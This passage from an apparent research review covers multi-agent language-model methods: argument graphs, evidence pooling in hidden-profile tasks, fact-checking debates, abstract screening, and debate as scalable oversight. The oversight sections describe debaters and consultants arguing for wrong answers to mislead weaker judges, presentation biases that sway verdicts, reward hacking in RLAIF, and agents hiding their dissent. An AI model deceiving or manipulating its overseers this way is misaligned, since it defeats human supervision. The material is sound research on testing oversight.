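No method performed best in every test. In 73 to 94 percent of cases, depending on the benchmark, the grounded extension contained every passage and so gave the model no information. The rule in the last row avoids those cases, but the researchers devised it after seeing results on these benchmarks, so its small gains need confirmation on new questions.

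None of the tests in this section compared argument graphs with plain voting using the same amount of computation. *ARGORA* calls its vote "compute-matched", but it only matches three answers to three experts, and leaves out the experts' comments on each other and the coordinator's scoring. It also set the models' randomness to zero, so the three answers would have been nearly identical. In the debate tests, a two-level graph for four speakers takes 12 calls just to write the arguments, while the vote takes five. The other studies did not compare their graphs with a vote. Any accuracy gain from argument graphs could therefore come from extra computation.

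### Are the scores made up?

If a language model invents both the arguments and their scores, the graph may only formalize the model's guesses. Bąba and Chudziak note that such systems never check their base scores or their labels of support and attack. The results above support this objection, since both ArgLLM and Qnt-Arg depended heavily on the claim's starting score. On CONFACT, telling the language model which passages the graph had accepted, but not their credibility scores, reduced accuracy from 78.2 to 76.7 percent.

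One way to set argument scores is to learn them from claims whose truth is known, so that no one has to rate each argument's strength. *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach. Because the DF-QuAD formula is differentiable, if it gives a true claim a score of 0.4, training can trace the error back through the calculation and adjust each argument's score.

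When an 8B model scored the arguments itself, the resulting verdicts were right for 58.5 percent of 750 claims that were true, false or uncertain. The best trained scorer raised this to 67.7 percent using the same arguments. The model was right 63.5 percent of the time when it answered directly, and 65.9 percent after training to do so. On a second dataset, training the scorer raised average accuracy across the three verdicts from 40.6 to 46.0 percent, but a model trained to answer directly reached 48.5 percent.

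The scores can therefore carry real information about the truth, but the reply is incomplete. The other three trained scorers reached only 58 to 59 percent on the first dataset. The best one also became worse at ranking arguments by quality, with an agreement with the expected order of 0.71, compared with 0.88 for the untrained scores (1 would be perfect). Training it to rank well raised agreement to 0.92 but cut accuracy to 58.4 percent. Even when a score produces the right verdict, it may not measure the argument's strength, as a reader would assume it does.

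### Inspecting and contesting a verdict

Most of these researchers value the graph less for accuracy than for letting people see why a system reached a verdict and correct it. An ordinary written explanation may not reflect how a model chose its answer. In an argument graph, a formula anyone can check computes the verdict from the displayed arguments and their scores, although the graph doesn't show why the model gave each argument its score.

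Freedman and colleagues prove that, in DF-QuAD, raising the score of an argument on the claim's side, or adding a new one, never lowers the claim's strength, and that doing the same on the opposing side never raises it. In one of their examples, a user spots a fallacy in an attacking argument and lowers its score from 0.9 to 0.5, which correctly changes the verdict from false to true.

*ARGORA* adds a way to find the arguments worth contesting. It removes each argument in turn and recalculates the claim's score. In the Curie example, removing Citation would lower the score from 0.77 to 0.35 and reverse the verdict, while removing Physics would only raise it to 0.92. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (2026) extends the idea to reusable graphs of decision options.

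The proof doesn't guarantee that an objection will make a difference. If five arguments with scores of 0.8 support a claim that starts at 0.5, the claim ends at 0.9998, and deleting one argument only lowers that to 0.9992. The formula also doesn't account for whether the user is right, so a mistaken objection can overturn a correct verdict just as easily.

None of these studies tested whether people make better decisions with such a graph. Freedman and colleagues planned human evaluations in their first paper, but in 2026 they again left them to future work, as *ARGORA* does. In *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making*, Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues (2026) imagine a doctor who changes a system's drug recommendation by adding a contraindication. They ask how easily people can find and correct mistakes in such a graph, and whether checking it takes longer than doing the work themselves.

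## Tests of teams that pool and check evidence

In most of the experiments so far, all agents had the same evidence. When agents hold or fetch different evidence, discussion can add information if they share what they have and use what they hear.

### A small hidden profile

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi built a hidden-profile task in which five agents choose among four candidates, each scored from 1 to 5 on ten equally weighted criteria. All five agents see the same four criteria, and each also sees two of the other six. These scores for the two leading candidates fit the design:

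| Candidate | Each shared criterion | Each divided criterion | Sum that one agent sees | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 5 | 2 | 4 × 5 + 2 × 2 = 24 | 32 |
| Right | 2 | 5 | 4 × 2 + 2 × 5 = 18 | 38 |

Each of the five agents initially sees the wrong candidate ahead by six points, so without discussion all five vote for that candidate. Each divided criterion that an agent learns from the others moves the balance three points towards the right candidate. Learning two only ties the candidates, so an agent must learn at least three of the four criteria it lacks before it has reason to switch. A team can therefore share half of its private evidence without improving its decision.

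### The 65-task benchmark

Li and colleagues collected 65 hidden-profile tasks in a benchmark called HiddenBench. They wrote three, adapted five from studies of human groups, and selected 57 from 200 that GPT-4.1 generated. They kept a generated task only if GPT-4.1 agents were right at least 80 percent of the time when given all the facts and at most 20 percent of the time when given only their own share.

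Across 15 models, single agents with all the facts chose correctly 80.7 percent of the time, while agents that each held part of the facts chose correctly 30.1 percent of the time after discussion. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest score after discussion, 67.1 percent, which was 31 points below its score with all the facts. A model's performance alone poorly predicted its performance in a team. All 15 models are now well behind the best models available.

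People find such tasks hard too. On three of them, participants in groups of four scored 12.5 percent correct before a 15-minute chat and 38.5 percent after it, compared with 60.4 percent for people who had all the facts. GPT-4.1 agents went from 0.8 to 23.3 percent, compared with 73.3 percent for agents that had all the facts.

To find out where the agents fail, Li and colleagues changed the discussion on 18 of the tasks (percent correct):

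| Discussion | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.7 | 17.3 |
| An extra agent summarises each round | 24.1 | 71.3 |
| Short structured exchange | 80.0 | 72.7 |
| Every agent's first message contains all its facts | 92.6 | 98.2 |

The last row shows that the agents could reach the right answer when they had the facts, so the main failure was that they didn't share them. An instruction to share all information helped only partly, raising GPT-4.1's score from 23.3 to 46.7 percent on the three tasks that people also tried.

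In the structured exchange, each agent spends two rounds giving one or two relevant facts and one reason why the leading option may be wrong. The agents then summarise the strongest evidence and the remaining uncertainty, and vote. This design is promising and takes little compute, but the results probably overstate its benefit for two reasons. First, each agent in the generated tasks has only one private fact, so requiring it to state one or two facts comes close to requiring full disclosure. An agent with a thousand lines of server logs would have to choose what to mention. Second, the ordinary discussions did unusually badly on these 18 tasks. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 17.3 percent on them, compared with 55.0 percent on the whole benchmark, so the gain on a typical task may be smaller.

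Instructing one of four agents to dissent had no consistent effect. Accuracy rose from 23.3 to 49.2 percent with GPT-4.1 but fell from 88.9 to 30.6 percent with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

### A debate that lost to a placebo

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi ran the ten-criteria task on 200 sets of candidates with Llama 3.1 8B, using five agents and three rounds:

| Method | Percent correct | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|
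| Vote over five answers, one per agent | 7.7 | 3,965 |
| Vote over 30 answers from the same agents' evidence | 1.0 | 23,002 |
| Debate | 18.2 | 23,604 |
| Placebo exchange | 24.8 | 34,819 |
| Random choice | 25.0 | – |
| One agent with all the evidence | 92.5 | 777 |

Debate beat both votes but did worse than random choice would. Its advantage over voting is weak evidence that the agents pooled what they knew. Each agent's own evidence points to the wrong candidate, so anything that spreads the answers across candidates will improve on voting.

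The placebo tests whether the content of the messages helps, by controlling for the extra answers and extra reading in debate. As in the MMLU-Pro experiment, agents take the same turns but read unrelated messages. Here the messages are about other sets of candidates and are cut or repeated to the same length. Debate scored 6.5 points lower than the placebo, with an interval from −14.9 to +1.3, so the experiment gives no sign that the content helped.

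It doesn't show that real messages do harm, either. The same four names recur in every task, so a message about other candidates still recommends one of those names. Such messages probably scattered the agents' choices across the four names, which would give about 25 percent. This fits the earlier finding that agents abandoned a unanimous wrong answer far more often after reading unrelated messages than after reading their peers' messages. The placebo exchange also used 48 percent more tokens.

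Every agent mentioned both of its private criteria in only 6 percent of tasks. If mentions were independent, the figure would have been 0.9 percent, which implies that agents mentioned a typical private criterion about 62 percent of the time. Much of the evidence therefore entered the discussion, and poor use of it must explain part of the failure. The model could add up the scores when it saw them all. When every agent received the full evidence from the second round on, debate scored 81.5 percent.

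The last row of the table shows that one agent with all the evidence was far more accurate than any team, at a thirtieth of the debate's cost. Dividing evidence among agents makes sense only if one agent can't have it all, for example because it is too long to read at once or because its owners can't share it.

### Where pooling breaks down

To pool evidence, an agent must disclose what it knows, the message must convey it accurately, and the agent reading it must combine it correctly with the other evidence. In *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, Chu and Shen (2026) tested these steps separately on small artificial problems with known correct probabilities.

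Teams can fail when agents' messages leave out the evidence needed to answer a question. Suppose one agent knows which of two connectors a customer ordered, and another knows which was delivered. If both types are equally likely, each agent can only give a 50 percent chance that they match. The agents can settle the question by exchanging the connector types, but not by exchanging their probabilities. In a larger version with several specifications, combining the agents' probabilities gave 44 correct answers out of 60, while passing the specifications to a final reader gave 60.

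Agents can pool their evidence by sharing only probabilities when the pieces of evidence are independent given the answer. Suppose a machine has an even chance of having a fault, and three sensors, each right 70 percent of the time, all report one. Each report multiplies the odds of a fault by 7/3, so together they give odds of about 12.7 to 1, or 93 percent. Averaging the estimates of three agents who each saw one report would give only 70 percent. Chu and Shen's two Qwen models recovered the correct joint probability in every such case, using a formula that multiplies the odds and counts shared evidence only once.

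Agents must also choose which facts to send. In one test, one agent held a manual of 16 or 64 entries, another knew which entry mattered, and messages could contain at most 64 tokens. The Qwen teams answered all 100 questions correctly when the second agent asked first, but only 74 when the first agent had to send what it could without knowing the question. Sending a compressed version of the manual in one message worked as well as asking first. When Gemma-4-E4B was supposed to ask, it left the question out of its message in 32 of 50 exchanges.

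A model can make mistakes even when a message contains all the information it needs. Given such a message, a compressed manual of 1,024 entries, the larger Qwen model answered only 22 of 25 questions correctly. When allowed to reason at greater length, it answered all 25.

These problems have no majority to defer to. In a discussion, an agent may have the decisive fact and go along with the others anyway. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, model this with three quantities:

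- c is how often an agent that disagrees with the visible majority states the majority's answer anyway.
- a is how often its private answer then changes as well.
- γ is how much more often open disagreement leads an agent to the right answer than to a wrong one.

When almost every agent on a team starts with the wrong answer, each round multiplies the share with the right answer by 1 − ca + (1 − c)γ, where c is how often agents go along with the majority. That share grows only if c is below γ / (γ + a). With γ = 0.6 and a = 0.5, the team can recover if c is below about 55 percent. If a is 0.9, the limit drops to 40 percent.

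The researchers estimated these rates by privately asking each agent for its answer in every round. Across nine models, discussion helped less the further a team was above its limit. Telling agents to answer honestly lowered c, while telling them to value cohesion raised it. Reasoning models did poorly for a different reason. They often voiced disagreement, but they also privately adopted the majority's answer and tended to share only the evidence that supported their own answer. Turning reasoning off increased the benefit of discussion.

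Mansuri and colleagues count an agent as "withholding" whenever it moves to the majority's answer, even if its private answer moves too, so their measure includes agents that the discussion persuaded. When they forced agents to always state their own answers, the benefit of discussion rose for only one of four models, GPT-4o mini. The other three already gave the same answer in public and in private.

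A fixed speaking order can't change when one of these failures occurs, so *Consilience* (2026) argues for a controller that decides during the discussion whether to ask for missing evidence, challenge an unsupported conclusion or stop.

### Checking claims against evidence

Fact checking is closer to real use, because agents work with documents that may be incomplete, outdated or false. Here a gain can come from the documents as easily as from the argument about them. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Debating Truth*, make it possible to separate the two. In their system, DebateCV, one debater supports a claim, another attacks it, and a moderator gives the verdict. All methods received the same evidence for 500 real claims: what human fact-checkers had used, what an automatic search had found, or nothing. Without any special training, the results with GPT-4o were (percent correct):

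| Method | Fact-checkers' evidence | Search results | No evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 64.2 | 52.2 | 34.4 |
| Vote of three agents | 71.2 | 54.4 | 47.6 |
| Two cooperating agents | 75.2 | 57.0 | 40.6 |
| Debate | 75.8 | 57.4 | 41.6 |

Better evidence mattered much more than the form of the exchange. For debate, search results added 15.8 points over no evidence, and the fact-checkers' evidence added another 18.4. Debate was 3.0 to 4.6 points better than voting when there was evidence to discuss and 6.0 points worse when there was none. Its lead over cooperation never exceeded one point, so assigning the agents opposite sides seems to have contributed very little. (The two debaters ran on the smaller GPT-4o mini, which may have held debate back slightly.)

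A debater arguing against a claim can still find a document that others have overlooked. In one example, the claim was that New Zealand's abortion law doesn't require medical care for a baby born alive. The single agent and the voters accepted it because parliament had rejected an amendment that would have required such care. The debater attacking the claim cited the Act itself, which already required it.

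He and colleagues then trained the moderator on synthetic debates. With Llama 3.1 8B and the fact-checkers' evidence, accuracy rose from 68.6 to 83.4 percent. A single agent trained on the same task reached 80.4 percent. The 3.0-point difference may partly reflect the moderator's second stage of training, on corrections of its own mistakes, which the single agent did not have. After the first stage alone, debate scored 0.8 points higher than the single agent with the fact-checkers' evidence and 3.0 points lower with search results.

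The trained moderator also scored 65.0 percent with no evidence, more than untrained GPT-4o debate scored with search results. It had probably learned which verdicts are common and which kinds of claim tend to be false, so accuracy on such a test may not reflect skill in weighing evidence.

Before training, the moderator wrongly declared the evidence conflicting in 26.2 percent of cases, about twice as often as a single agent (12.6 percent). After training, it did so in 1.5 percent. This change matters for any system with a neutral verdict, because an untrained judge may mistake disagreement between two confident debaters for conflict in the evidence.

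### One agent for each document

In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*, Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025) give each retrieved document to a separate agent, which answers from that document alone. An aggregator compares the answers and explains its conclusion, and the agents may then revise their answers, for up to three rounds. The aim is to keep answers that differ because the question is ambiguous and to discard false ones. For example, if documents give 1963, 1956 and 1998 as Michael Jordan's birth year, a good answer includes 1963, which is right for the basketball player, and 1956, which is right for a professor of the same name, but leaves out 1998, which is false.

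Their system, MADAM-RAG, did better than one prompt containing all the documents. An answer counted only if it had every correct item and no false one (percent correct, one prompt first):

| Model | Documents with false information | Ambiguous names | Both, plus irrelevant documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 27.3 → 43.1 | 54.2 → 58.2 | 32.6 → 34.4 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 38.5 → 57.7 | 41.2 → 52.7 | 20.6 → 26.4 |
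| GPT-4o mini | 21.0 → 38.5 | 51.5 → 63.0 | 25.0 → 28.0 |

Much of this gain doesn't depend on discussion among the agents. With Llama on the first test, a single round followed by the aggregator scored 37.8 percent, achieving two thirds of the improvement, and discussion added the remaining 5.3 points. Reading documents separately also keeps a well-supported answer from crowding out another. When Wang and colleagues increased the number of documents supporting one of two correct answers, the single prompt's accuracy fell by up to 8 percent, while MADAM-RAG's barely changed.

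Adding up to three false documents that gave the same wrong answer cut the single prompt's accuracy by 46 percent. MADAM-RAG's accuracy also fell but stayed higher. Retrieval can also make answers less accurate than using no documents. On the test with false information, GPT-4o mini scored 31.0 percent from memory and 21.0 percent with all the documents in its prompt. The comparison between MADAM-RAG and the single prompt is uneven because MADAM-RAG may call the model three times for every document.

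In *Tool-MAD* (2026), each debater has a different search tool and can search again during the debate. The paper reports gains of up to 35 percent over earlier debate systems. In its own tests, part of this gain came from the variety of tools and the rewriting of search queries, so it reflects access to evidence as well as argument. The best reason to debate here may be that agents can use objections to decide what to search for next.

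### Screening studies for medical reviews

A systematic review gathers all the studies on a medical question, and finding them often requires reading thousands of abstracts. *Large language model-based multiagent collaboration for abstract screening toward automated systematic reviews* (Akinseloyin, Jiang and Palade, 2026) compared voting, debate and adjudication on 28 reviews with 66,622 records. Three small models (GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash) judged whether each abstract met each inclusion criterion, and a program ranked the abstracts by their scores. In the debate, each model saw the others' answers and reasons and could revise its own once. In adjudication, the stronger Gemini 1.5 Pro either gave its own answer or graded the three models' answers, which were then weighted by those grades.

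The table gives results for 20 reviews of treatments, then for 8 reviews of diagnostic tests. Average precision is high when the relevant studies come early in the ranking. Work saved is the share of records that reviewers could leave unread after finding 95 percent of the relevant ones, minus the 5 percent that a random order would save.

| Method | Average precision | Relevant studies found in first 10% of records | Work saved | Total cost |
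|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash alone | 0.389 / 0.266 | 62% / 61% | 48% / 53% | $13 |
| Vote | 0.462 / 0.341 | 67% / 65% | 61% / 68% | $111 |
| Vote after debate | 0.456 / 0.328 | 68% / 65% | 59% / 58% | $526 |
| Adjudicator answers | 0.427 / 0.284 | 67% / 64% | 52% / 55% | $1,613 |
| Adjudicator weights the answers | 0.452 / 0.345 | 66% / 64% | 53% / 59% | $1,613 |

(The vote averages the models' scores. The cost of the vote after debate seems to count the first answers three times; counting them once gives about $304.)

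Voting saved the most work and cost about a fifteenth as much as adjudication. According to the study's abstract, voting also had the highest average precision, but the weighted version scored 0.004 higher on the diagnostic reviews. That difference is not meaningful with eight reviews that vary widely.

On the treatment reviews, debate raised the average precision of the weakest model, Haiku, from 0.290 to 0.419, while GPT-4o mini's fell from 0.395 to 0.376. Debate also made the three models' rankings more alike, so voting after it worked no better overall than voting before it. All three models read the same abstracts, so this tested the checking of shared evidence. The result matches the benchmark tests that compared voting with debate.

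The savings are also theoretical, because reviewers can't know when they have found 95 percent of the relevant studies. A review that misses the other 5 percent may reach a different conclusion. Using these systems to order the list of studies is therefore safer than using them to decide when to stop reading.

### What a complete protocol would need

An evidence-based protocol has to begin with agents sharing their evidence. The hidden-profile results support requiring agents to state their facts before recommending anything, and the lookup problems support letting an agent request information when it knows what is needed. Researchers have tested both rules, but mostly on tasks where each agent has few facts or the right question is obvious.

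Attribution lets other agents check each claim against its source. Chu and Shen had agents choose which facts to send while a program copied the values, so the agents could not misquote them. In MADAM-RAG, each agent bases its first answer on one document. Neither experiment compares a team that records its sources with an otherwise identical team that doesn't, so neither measures the effect of attribution itself.

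Grading sources means judging how reliable each one is and whether they are independent of each other. A protocol that only counts documents will treat three websites that copy one press release as three pieces of evidence, although they are one. The adjudicator in the screening study graded the models' answers, not the sources. The closest test of source grading is the fact-checking experiment with credibility scores and argument graphs, where the gains were small and inconsistent.

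A record of dissent would include each agent's answer before the discussion, its final answer, and any unresolved objections. The results of Mansuri and colleagues show why final statements aren't enough. In the study of Japanese law, answers with split votes were less reliable, which suggests that such a record could help users decide which answers to check more closely. None of the experiments in this section measured whether people who see such a record make better decisions.

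None of them tested all these parts together either. A fair test would compare the team with a single agent that has all the evidence and the same number of tokens. If the evidence is too long for one agent's context window, the test would use a placebo exchange as the control instead.

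## Experiments in which a weaker judge decides after a debate

The members of a team that pools evidence all work toward the right answer, whereas in judged debate one debater usually argues for a wrong one. In these experiments, researchers either hired people to debate or prompted existing models without training them to debate, then measured how often the judge chose the right answer.

### When only the debaters have read the text

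Early experiments used questions about long stories that the judge couldn't read. In 2022 Parrish and colleagues tried this with human debaters, who had one turn each in one version and two in another. Neither version significantly improved the judges' accuracy. Michael and colleagues did find a gain over consultancy in 2023, using skilled human debaters. In 2024 Khan and colleagues used language models as debaters. People judging those debates were right up to 88 percent of the time, according to *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025).

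Michael and colleagues attribute 46 percent of judges' errors after debates to mistakes by the honest debater, and 52 percent of their errors after consultancies to consultants who obscured the relevant evidence. They expect debate's advantage over consultancy to grow as debaters and consultants become more skilled, because honest debaters would make fewer mistakes and consultants would obscure more evidence. That seems reasonable, but a more skilled dishonest debater could also make the honest debater's job harder.

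When the judge can't see the text, debate is partly a way of delivering evidence. If the question is why a character left home and one debater quotes the sentence that gives the reason, the judge can read the answer instead of guessing between two. A consultant arguing for the wrong answer won't quote that sentence, but an opponent in a debate will. Debate can therefore beat consultancy even if the arguments around the quotations add nothing. Elasky and colleagues point out that debate's advantage weakens when the judge can see the passage too. Giving judges both sides' quotations without the arguments would show how much the arguments contribute.

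A person supervising a much more capable system might have all the relevant facts and still be unable to follow the reasoning. Quotations don't solve that problem, though stopping one agent from controlling what the judge sees is useful. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that on some questions both debaters' best arguments might be too complex for the judge, and the debate would end in a stalemate.

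### When the judge sees the same material

Kenton and colleagues tested both kinds of gap, using nine tasks with 128 questions each. Gemini 1.5 Pro did most of the debating, and the judges ranged from the small Gemma 7B up to Gemini 1.5 Pro itself. Debate beat consultancy on every task. It did less well against a judge with no help at all:

- **On three reading tasks with a hidden text,** debate was better than a judge without the text, but not better than a judge who could read it.
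- **On six tasks with nothing hidden,** including mathematics, logic and science, debate had a small advantage or none. This was so even for judges of a suitable strength, meaning weaker than the debaters but not too weak.

More turns, a choice among several candidate arguments, worked examples and step-by-step reasoning by the judge made little difference. Kenton and colleagues suspect that this is partly because developers tune models to answer questions directly, which gives them less practice at weighing a debate. Training models specifically to judge might help.

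They also found that stronger debaters led to more accurate judges, though the effect was smaller than in earlier studies. This matters because the method has to keep working as debaters improve. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) reports a similarly hopeful pattern on questions about common misconceptions, where the debaters' success at misleading the judge stayed flat as their general ability rose, while the judge's performance rose with its own ability. According to Elasky and colleagues' summary of that study, debate was the most successful of the four oversight games tested for a given gap in ability between the supervised system and its overseer, but success fell in all four as that gap widened.

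### People who start with an opinion

People rarely have strong views about a short story they haven't read. Rahman and colleagues chose a subject on which they do. They recruited 34 people with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, and asked them to judge factual claims, such as whether homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones. Either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o consultant argued from supplied sources for three rounds, and the judges could ask questions. There were 448 sessions of each kind (percent correct, before and after):

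| Judges | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2 → 70.1 | 61.4 → 60.0 |
| Mainstream beliefs | 64.2 → 71.1 | 63.4 → 56.0 |
| Sceptical beliefs | 62.0 → 69.0 | 59.3 → 64.3 |

Debate helped both mainstream judges and sceptics by about seven points. It beat consultancy by 15 points among mainstream judges but by only 5 among sceptics. The 5-point lead could be due to chance, and so could the difference between the two groups.

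The consultant argued for the wrong answer in about half the sessions. According to the published counts, judges were right in 84 percent of sessions with a correct consultant and 37 percent with an incorrect one. If those rates held, a consultant that was right more than about 70 percent of the time would leave judges more accurate than debate did. So a win over this form of consultancy doesn't show that debate would beat an ordinary, mostly reliable assistant. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, argue more generally that the experiments used to study debate don't carry over to other oversight methods.

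A good argument for debate is that a supervisor usually doesn't know how reliable the assistant is, and a debate between a right and a wrong answer always includes someone presenting the right one. In Kenton and colleagues' tests of open consultancy, judges were equally convinced whether the consultant had chosen a right or a wrong answer, so a weak judge would have rewarded the consultant's honest mistakes as well as its correct answers.

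People also had a better idea of how confident to be after a debate than after a consultancy. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome, where lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Stating 50 percent confidence every time would score 0.25, so judges did only slightly better than that after debate and worse after consultancy.

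### A larger experiment with unfamiliar subjects

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested 507 people across five conditions. The claims concerned ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, including supersonic passenger aircraft. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each argued for three turns of at most 100 words. Each person judged a single debate or consultancy, and about half started with a false general belief, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed.

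Debate raised accuracy statistically significantly, from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, while accuracy under consultancy changed little, from 51.3 to 48.8 percent. The debate group happened to start ten points lower, which exaggerates the contrast. The two groups' final scores differ by 8.9 points, and the percentages imply groups of 92 and 80 people, so this difference could easily be chance. In a group of 92, 57.6 percent is also not clearly better than a coin toss. In a larger pool, which adds the people who went on to discuss their debate in groups, 61.3 percent were right after the debate. Among those in the pool who were at least 75 percent confident, 74 percent were right, so confidence gave some indication of which verdicts were correct.

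Another condition tested whether people could apply what they had learned from a debate to a related question. For example, someone might read a debate about American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s, then answer a question about an accident in 2000. In this condition 58.4 percent answered correctly (interval 49 to 67 percent), which is not significantly better than chance. Carro and colleagues say the benefit appears to transfer, because accuracy was nearly the same as when people answered the question they had seen debated. But the interval for that difference runs from −15 to +13 points, which includes a complete loss of the benefit.

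The way a debate is presented also affects the judge's accuracy. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) found, with 369 participants, that changing only the presentation of one side moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards that side. Debaters trained to win have more reason to look for such weaknesses than debaters that are only prompted. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) addresses this problem.

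### Panels of judges

If individual judges are unreliable, several might do better. Carro and colleagues grouped their human judges' verdicts and took a majority vote within each group. Accuracy rose from 43.1 percent before the debate to 62.5 percent after it, and from 45.8 to 65.3 percent when they weighted each vote by the judge's confidence. Both gains are statistically significant and larger than the gain for single judges.

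Part of the extra gain comes from majority voting itself, which raises accuracy when judges are usually right and lowers it when they are usually wrong. If a debate raises individual accuracy from 45 to 61 percent, the accuracy of a majority vote among three independent judges rises from 43 to 66 percent. Still, 65 percent is the best result people achieved in this study, and collecting a few more independent verdicts is a simple improvement.

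Discussion among the judges did not detectably improve their accuracy. Human panels were right 63.0 percent of the time after reading the debate and 62.2 percent after discussing it. In mixed panels, one person deliberated with two language models, each arguing for one of the claims. The accuracy of the people in these panels rose from 54.3 to 57.1 percent, a change that could also be due to chance.

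Panels of model judges behaved much like the agreement-seeking teams described earlier. Experimenters formed three-member panels of Claude Sonnet 4 and gave each member either a true or a false general belief about the topic. Requiring consensus lowered accuracy from 49.0 to 44.0 percent. Accuracy fell most, from 92.6 to 81.9 percent, in panels where most members held the true belief. When consensus was required, minority members changed their answers 54 percent of the time and majority members 5 percent, compared with 25 and 8 percent when it was not.

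Variety among the judges seems to reduce this problem. Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3 to 64.3 percent in panels of seven judges with different models and different personas, while accuracy fell from 50.9 to 48.1 percent in panels of seven copies of one model. Because the varied panels differed in both respects, it is unclear whether the models or the personas were responsible, though personas alone usually made results worse in the benchmark tests. Increasing the panel from three judges to seven brought no reliable gain.

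### When a critic helps a model judge

Elasky and colleagues studied what determines whether debate helps when the judge can see everything. A proposer writes a solution to a programming problem or to a puzzle from ARC-AGI-2, which asks for the rule behind a set of coloured grids. A critic agrees or disagrees, and a weaker judge decides whether the solution is right. They compare this with open consultancy, in which the proposer defends the same solution without a critic. Because the proposer never has to defend an answer it rejects, consultancy is harder to beat here than in most earlier experiments.

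They scored the judges by macro-F1, which averages one score for recognising right solutions and another for recognising wrong ones. If 60 percent of the solutions are right, a judge that accepts everything has an accuracy of 60 percent but a macro-F1 of only 37.5. The last column below shows how often the judge had worked through the problem for itself before reaching a correct verdict:

| Debaters and judge | Task | Gain over consultancy (points) | Judge checked for itself: consultancy → debate (%) |
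|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, judged by Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 7.3 or 14.0, depending on the judge's prompt | 99 → 98 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged by Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88 → 91 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, judged by Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100 → 100 |
| gpt-oss-120B, judged by gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 (not significant) | 82 → 31 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, judged by Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) | 67 → 53 |

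Debate can raise macro-F1 without improving judgement, because the score also depends on how many solutions a judge accepts. If half the solutions are right, a judge who accepts half of them at random scores 50, while one who accepts 90 percent at random scores about 40. Judges tend to accept more solutions after hearing a consultant, so debate could score higher just by making them accept fewer. But they would then also reject more right solutions. In the three pairings where debate raised macro-F1, judges accepted wrong solutions 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points less often and rejected right ones at about the same rate, so their judgement did improve.

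This kind of improvement is valuable if the verdicts will serve as training rewards. Rewarding a wrong solution reinforces flawed reasoning, which is worse than missing a chance to reinforce a correct solution.

Elasky and colleagues give two conditions to explain why some pairings gained and others didn't. The critic has to be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and in the two pairings that gained nothing, its advantage was about zero. It isn't enough for a model to be better at checking solutions than at writing them, because that was true of every debater in the table.

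The judge also has to check the critic's objection. A good critic might name an input on which the program fails, or a grid cell that breaks the proposed rule. Judges in the three successful pairings nearly always did their own derivation. The gpt-oss judge did so in 82 percent of its correct verdicts after a consultancy, but in only 31 percent after a debate. With a critic present, it tended to summarise what the two sides had said.

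Both conditions failed in the same two pairings, so the experiment can't show what happens when only one of them holds. The experiment has only five pairings, and the rates of checking come partly from small samples of transcripts. Those rates also cover only correct verdicts, so they don't show how carefully a judge checks a critic that is wrong. In the successful pairings, the judges' scores ended within three points of the critics' own, so someone who trusted the critic could skip the judge and lose little. A judge is meant for cases where nobody can trust the critic, which the experiment didn't test because all its critics were trying to be right.

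Extra computation doesn't explain debate's gains on the programming problems, because adding a second, independent consultant still gave worse results than debate. Elasky and colleagues have not run this two-consultant control on the puzzles.

### Why rebuttals added nothing

Most of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. When Elasky and colleagues removed the later speeches, the judges in the successful pairings gave the same verdict in 94 to 99 percent of cases. This seems at odds with the theory, in which a debate needs many rounds to narrow a dispute to something the judge can check, but here the judge could check a failing input as soon as the critic named it. In the prime-counting game, by contrast, stopping after one round would leave the judge with a range of 32 numbers.

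Rebuttals might still matter on questions where no single objection settles the case, or in training, where they give models more to learn from. The debates in these experiments are also free-form. The debaters write ordinary prose and don't have to break a claim into parts or commit to an answer on each. *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026) examines this kind of debate. The guarantees for structured protocols don't extend to free-form debate.

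For grading one answer at a time, a practical version of debate takes little compute. A model generates an answer, an independent critic checks it once, and the judge sees both the answer and the critique. Before relying on this setup, a developer can use a sample of answers whose correctness is known to measure whether the critic outperforms the judge and whether the judge checks the critic's objections.

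### Model judges that already know the subject

The model judges in the experiment by Carro and colleagues had no hidden text to learn about. The table shows how six of them did when the experimenters gave them no beliefs to adopt (percent correct):

| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 | 96.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 | 91.3 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 | 84.8 |
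| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 | 78.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8 | 90.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3 | 47.5 |

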